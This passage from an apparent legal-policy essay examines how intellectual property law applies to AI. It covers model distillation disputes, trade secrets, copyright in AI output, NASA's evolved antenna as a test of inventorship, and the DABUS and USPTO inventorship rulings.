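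Suppose that a student model must learn to tell cats, foxes and dogs apart. For a picture of a slender, reddish cat, the teacher outputs 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for dog. A human label would be just "cat", which amounts to targets of 1, 0 and 0. The student currently outputs 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. As in the earlier example, the slope for each animal's score is the student's probability minus the target, and a negative slope means that the algorithm raises the score:

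| Animal | Student's output | Slope with the human label | Slope with the teacher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fox | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Dog | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.18 |

The algorithm lowers the student's scores for "fox" and "dog" equally when it uses the human label. When it uses the teacher's output, it lowers the "dog" score one and a half times as much as the "fox" score, so the student also learns that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog. The teacher learned this from its own training data, which the student's developer may never have seen.

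Companies that sell access to language models often provide only the text of an answer, without all the probabilities behind it. The student model's developer can still collect questions and answers and train the student on them like any other text. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes the project. It reports that distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

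In distillation, the teacher's answers serve as training data, and the company sells those answers to its customers. This also weakens an assumption in the 2021 statement. Drexl and colleagues thought that a competitor could in principle design another model of comparable accuracy, and that access to training data usually mattered more for staying ahead.

### The dispute of 2026 and finding 16

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate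 research technique, but they object to the scale of its use and to the way the companies obtained access, which they say violated the American developers' terms of use.

In July, US officials had already warned Chinese officials in Chengdu that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed a standard technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described under that name in 2015. But using it can still breach a contract, and the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

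People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. This is legally different because the Chinese companies published those models' weights for others to use.

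Legally, the dispute tests finding 16. Trade secret law still works well for a company if someone steals the weights it keeps on its own servers. It helps much less against a student model, because the developer doesn't need the weights to train one. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive even allows people to study and test a product that they lawfully possess, or that is available to the public, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. Contract terms can create such a duty, but they bind only those who agreed to them, not someone who trains a model on answers that other users have posted online.

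Technical barriers have drawbacks too. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An honest customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

None of this shows that developers need a new intellectual property right. Copyright in the weights would not stop distillation, since the student model has its own weights and may have a different architecture. Only a right in the model's functionality would cover distillation. In 2012, the Court of Justice refused to let copyright protect a program's functionality because that would allow companies to monopolise ideas, and Drexl and colleagues relied on that judgment in 2021. Their test for a new right was whether developers would invest too little without it. Distillation saves competitors time and money,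 but that does not show whether developers would invest too little.

Finding 16 remains convincing for stolen weights. For student models, the claim that existing law and technical barriers are sufficient should now be rated no higher than "likely", the group's lower grade.

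## Outputs, applications and the human author or inventor

Ownership of a model's output is a separate question from control of the model. The Munich group gave its most explicit advice on legal method in answering the 2019 paper's sixth question, where it asked lawyers to distinguish a model's direct output from its application. The direct output is what the model produces, such as a probability, a list of numbers or a text, and the application is what a person or device then does with it. The two can raise different legal questions, so a lawyer should analyse them separately.

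Suppose a model calculates the proportions of metals for an alloy that resists cracking, and a manufacturer casts turbine blades from it. The direct output is a list of percentages, which copyright would not protect. The blade is an application, and the manufacturer might be able to patent it. With a text generator, the direct output may itself be something people want to own, and the application might be publishing it. If the text repeats a novel from the training data, the publisher may infringe copyright even if it never had the model's weights.

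### NASA's evolved antenna

The tenth question concerns evolutionary algorithms, which search for a good design by a process modelled on natural selection. The example is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in March 2006. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they developed the antenna.

Each candidate antenna was a short list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A program generated lists at random, and a simulator calculated how well each resulting antenna would work. The program kept the better candidates, altered and recombined their instructions, and repeated the process. For the version that flew, the score was a product of three numbers, and a lower score was better:

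F = signal reflection × gain error × gain unevenness

Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, measured in decibels against an ideal antenna that radiates equally everywhere. At angles from 40° to 80°, the mission required a gain of at least 0, but the engineers set a target of 2. A candidate that fell short of the target received a penalty equal to the shortfall. Below the required minimum, every further decibel cost three times as much. The engineers then weighted the penalties by angle. These are the results for the lower of the satellite's two radio frequencies:

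| Gain at one angle | Penalty | Weighted, 40° to 80° | Weighted, 0° to 35° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| −1.0 | 2 + (3 × 1) = 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The factor of three and the weights are engineering judgements. With other numbers, the search would have favoured other antennas. People made decisions at every other step too:

| Step | What the computer did | What people decided |
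|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | Generated lists of instructions | The antenna is a single wire without branches, built from a few kinds of instruction |
| Scoring | Simulated each antenna and calculated F | Which properties count, and how much |
| Selection | Kept candidates with better scores | How strongly to favour them |
| Mutation | Altered and recombined instructions | Which changes are possible, and how often they occur |
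| Repetition | Ran the cycle again | When to stop and how many runs to make |
| Built device | Nothing | Which design to build, and whether it passed its tests |

A change of plan during the project shows how much the first of these decisions mattered. The engineers had originally told the program to design an antenna with four identical arms, and it had produced a good one. Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the satellites also needed a signal straight overhead. Any antenna with that symmetry has a dead spot there, so searching through more four-armed designs would not have helped. The engineers switched to a single arm and had a new antenna within a month. They ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely, and added the score for unevenness because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

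Yet nobody designed the antenna's shape, which looked like a bent paper clip. Linden and colleagues thought an expert would probably not have produced it. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair.

In the terms of the sixth question, the direct output was a list of lengths and angles, and the application was the antenna, a piece of bent wire on a satellite. A patent would cover the antenna, so the lawyer has to ask who contributed to its design. Much of the answer is in the right-hand column of the table.

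### What the institute concluded in 2021

The 2019 paper gave lawyers three factual premises about outputs: a trained model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, models are "not autonomous", and every application needs human input. The group published its legal conclusions in the 2021 statement.

Drexl and colleagues concluded in finding 21 that output AI generates "autonomously" clearly has no copyright protection, because copyright rewards human creativity. They did not think that fully autonomous AI existed, so the practical question was how much a person has to guide the tool. They set no threshold because the uses of AI, from translation software to computer-generated paintings, seemed too varied for one.

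Finding 22 is that a new right for AI output is not justified "according to the current state of knowledge". Rewarding a creator's personality and effort can justify a right, but not when there is no creator. The remaining possible justification is that people would invest too little without the right, a test the group also applied to models. The group put the burden of proving such a market failure on those who want the right, and thought that nobody had yet met it. Companies have since generated vast amounts of text and images without such a right, so a market failure looks even harder to prove now. In 1988, the British Parliament took the opposite course and gave copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them.

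The group was equally confident about patents, concluding in finding 24 that "the current use of AI as a tool" does not challenge the concept of the inventor. Engineers had used neural networks and evolutionary algorithms for decades, and still had to express the problem mathematically, choose the data, define the score and interpret the results. Random starting values did not make the machine independent either, because they come from a program that somebody chose to run.

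Finding 24 covers only how AI was used at the time, and its reasoning holds only "as long as a human conceives the overall computational process" and specifies how to carry it out. These limits are easy to miss when the finding is quoted. The group said it did not know how far AI involvement might go in future.

In finding 26, Drexl and colleagues thought it likely that AI raises no practical problem for designs, because a design has to be new but does not have to be anyone's personal creation. If there is no human designer, nobody has a personal claim to be named as one. They thought, however, that lawyers might have to reconsider in theory the role of the human designer.

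Finding 25, also only "likely", concerns a more serious problem. A patentable invention must involve an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person with the usual tools of the field. If neural networks are among those tools, more inventions become obvious. For example, an examiner would find the antenna's shape astonishing if the skilled engineer had only a pencil, but might consider it the product of a routine search if the engineer had evolutionary software. This would also affect applicants who never used AI, because the test concerns what a skilled person could have done, not how the applicant worked.

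Kim and colleagues proposed a way to apply the existing test. The examiner would imagine a team that includes a machine learning specialist, and ask whether this team would have turned to machine learning and whether routine use of it would have led to the invention. This is sensible but hard to do. Drexl and colleagues pointed out that the examiner cannot know which data the imaginary team would have had, and would have to reconstruct the path from the direct output, a set of numbers, to its application in the features of the patent claim.

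### Whether stating a goal is enough

The 2022 article by Kim and colleagues is the fullest defence of the tool view. It takes seven assumptions from the legal literature, sets out what each would mean for patent law, explains the technology, and then returns to the legal question. One is that a person only has to state a problem for the machine to solve it.

The simplest example in "Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence" is the equation 4x = 16. Suppose nobody knows the answer. A programmer could have the computer try every number in turn, train a model on solved examples, or use a guided search, in which the computer changes x step by step according to how close 4x comes to 16. Although the answer is unknown at the start, the method is known in all three cases, and a person has to supply it.

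For the guided search, they suggest minimising 4x − 16. Taken literally, this would fail, because the expression keeps falling as x becomes more negative: at x = −100 it is −416. The programmer has to minimise the distance from zero, for example the square:

(4x − 16)²

This is 144 at x = 1, 16 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 4. The mistake somewhat supports the article's argument, since a computer would have carried out the wrong instruction exactly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the inventor is the person who decides how to apply machine learning to the problem, not someone who only states a goal or develops a general-purpose method such as backpropagation.

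Several scholars had argued the contrary. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, wrote in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that machines had been "autonomously generating patentable results for at least twenty years". Abbott wants patents to name the AI as inventor, partly because taking credit for a machine's work devalues the work of real inventors. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu argued in 2018 that AI systems reach solutions that neither programmers nor users can predict, and that patent law should no longer depend on finding a human behind them. Tim Dornis argues that the link between a person's input and the solution breaks as the system evolves.

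Kim and colleagues do not answer Dornis's point adequately. They reply that the output is predictable because a person could in principle do the same calculations on paper, given a prohibitively long time. That shows that the result follows from the instructions, but not that anyone foresaw it. No NASA engineer had the shape of the antenna in mind before the program ran. Their argument that an algorithm merely finds solutions which "already exist within a search space" has a similar weakness, since every novel already exists among the possible sequences of letters.

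Their argument is stronger for accidental discoveries. Someone discovered decaffeinated coffee by chance and still got a patent. The law has never required inventors to foresee their results, and an engineer who sets up a search and recognises a good antenna among the candidates has done more than many chemists who discovered something by luck. The tool view was the better one for the systems both sides were discussing before 2022, because Abbott's opponents could point to detailed human preparation in case after case.

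### The premises in 2026

Anyone who has asked a chatbot the same question twice will doubt that the same input gives the same output. For the model itself, the premise still holds, apart from small rounding differences. Given "The cat sat on the", it calculates the same probabilities each time. A separate program then draws the next word at random according to them, a step called sampling. The developer can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T, which turns each probability p into a new one, q:

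qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With only three possible words, the effect would be:

| Next word | Model's probability (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

A different word early on changes the later predictions, so two answers can soon diverge completely. Anyone who knew the seed could repeat the draw, but users normally don't know it.

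A lawyer should therefore apply the premise to the model, not to the chatbot as a product. The premise is also of little help in judging human control. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office treated the variety of outputs that one prompt can produce as a sign that the user does not control the expression. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not make the user an author. That conclusion agrees with finding 21, although the Office's reasoning is not what one would expect from the 2019 paper, which emphasizes repeatable outputs.

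Agents make the premise that models are "not autonomous" harder to defend. In an agent, a language model works through a task in many steps. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and revise the program, so its own earlier outputs determine much of what it does next. Kim and colleagues defined autonomy as self-determination, including the ability to disobey instructions, and by that definition a computer still has none. The test for inventorship is less demanding and depends on who worked out how to solve the problem.

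The mathematical results of October 2026 bear directly on this. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

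People still chose the problems, many of which earlier mathematicians had formulated, and built and trained the system. They also had to check the results, though about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. But in most cases nobody told the model how to approach the particular problem. Kim and colleagues had cited the view that telling a computer what to do without telling it how was "unrealistic, at least in the foreseeable future", but it happened in mathematics less than five years later.

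These results do not refute finding 24, because it applies only when a human conceives the process for solving the problem, and no human did so for these problems. They also will not produce a test case, because a proof is not patentable and so has no inventor in the legal sense.

The difficulty will come with technical problems. Suppose that an engineer gives an agent NASA's specification and asks for an antenna. The agent chooses a single-wire design, writes the scoring formula, runs the search and returns a design. It has then made most of the decisions that humans made in the table above. Under the rule that Kim and colleagues proposed, the agent's developer is not the inventor because they built only a general-purpose tool. The engineer, who stated the goal, is not the inventor either, unless choosing and testing the design is enough to qualify. The invention might then have no inventor,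 as Dornis predicted. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design and materials research, so such a case may soon arise.

### Who can be the inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, forced courts to consider whether an AI system can be an inventor by filing patent applications for a food container and a flashing light. He named DABUS, a system he had built using neural networks, as the inventor. An Australian judge accepted this in 2021 as "simply recognising the reality", but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, the European Patent Office's board of appeal and the UK Supreme Court all held that an inventor must be a human being.

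In these rulings, the courts only interpreted the word "inventor" and did not investigate whether DABUS had invented anything by itself. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2023 that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

German and Swiss courts have since shown how that might work. In 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice let Thaler's application proceed with him named as inventor and a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. It accepted, much as the Munich group had, that no existing system searched for technical solutions without human preparation or influence. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court refused to register DABUS as inventor but allowed Thaler to be registered instead. Both courts required little human contribution for inventorship. This keeps such inventions patentable,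 but Abbott would object that the register may then name someone who did not find the solution.

American law is stricter and requires an inventor to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to assess AI-assisted inventions with the factors that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, but it withdrew that guidance in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025), the Office reasoned that a test for joint inventors cannot apply where one of the supposed inventors is a machine. Under USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the same standard applies whether or not anyone used AI.

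Practitioners disagree about how much this changes. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) argue, in effect, that the law is the same and only the administration has changed, with examiners now instructed to be more generous. Rich and Borella are right about the law. The Office now classes AI with laboratory equipment, as finding 24 did, but calling AI a tool does not prove that its user conceived the result.

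The guidance does not bind the courts, and as of November 2026 no judge had ruled on it. That month, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reported that the American law firm Nixon Peabody expects defendants in patent suits to argue that no human conceived the invention. The firm also thinks a recent decision, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, suggests that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims to which people contributed.

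Nixon Peabody advises keeping the prompts. If a researcher gives a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet specified conditions, the prompts are good evidence that the researcher directed the work. A researcher who asks it to find every possible treatment in all available cancer data has stated little more than a goal, and would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. If neither is possible, the firm suggests considering trade secret protection, which does not require an inventor.
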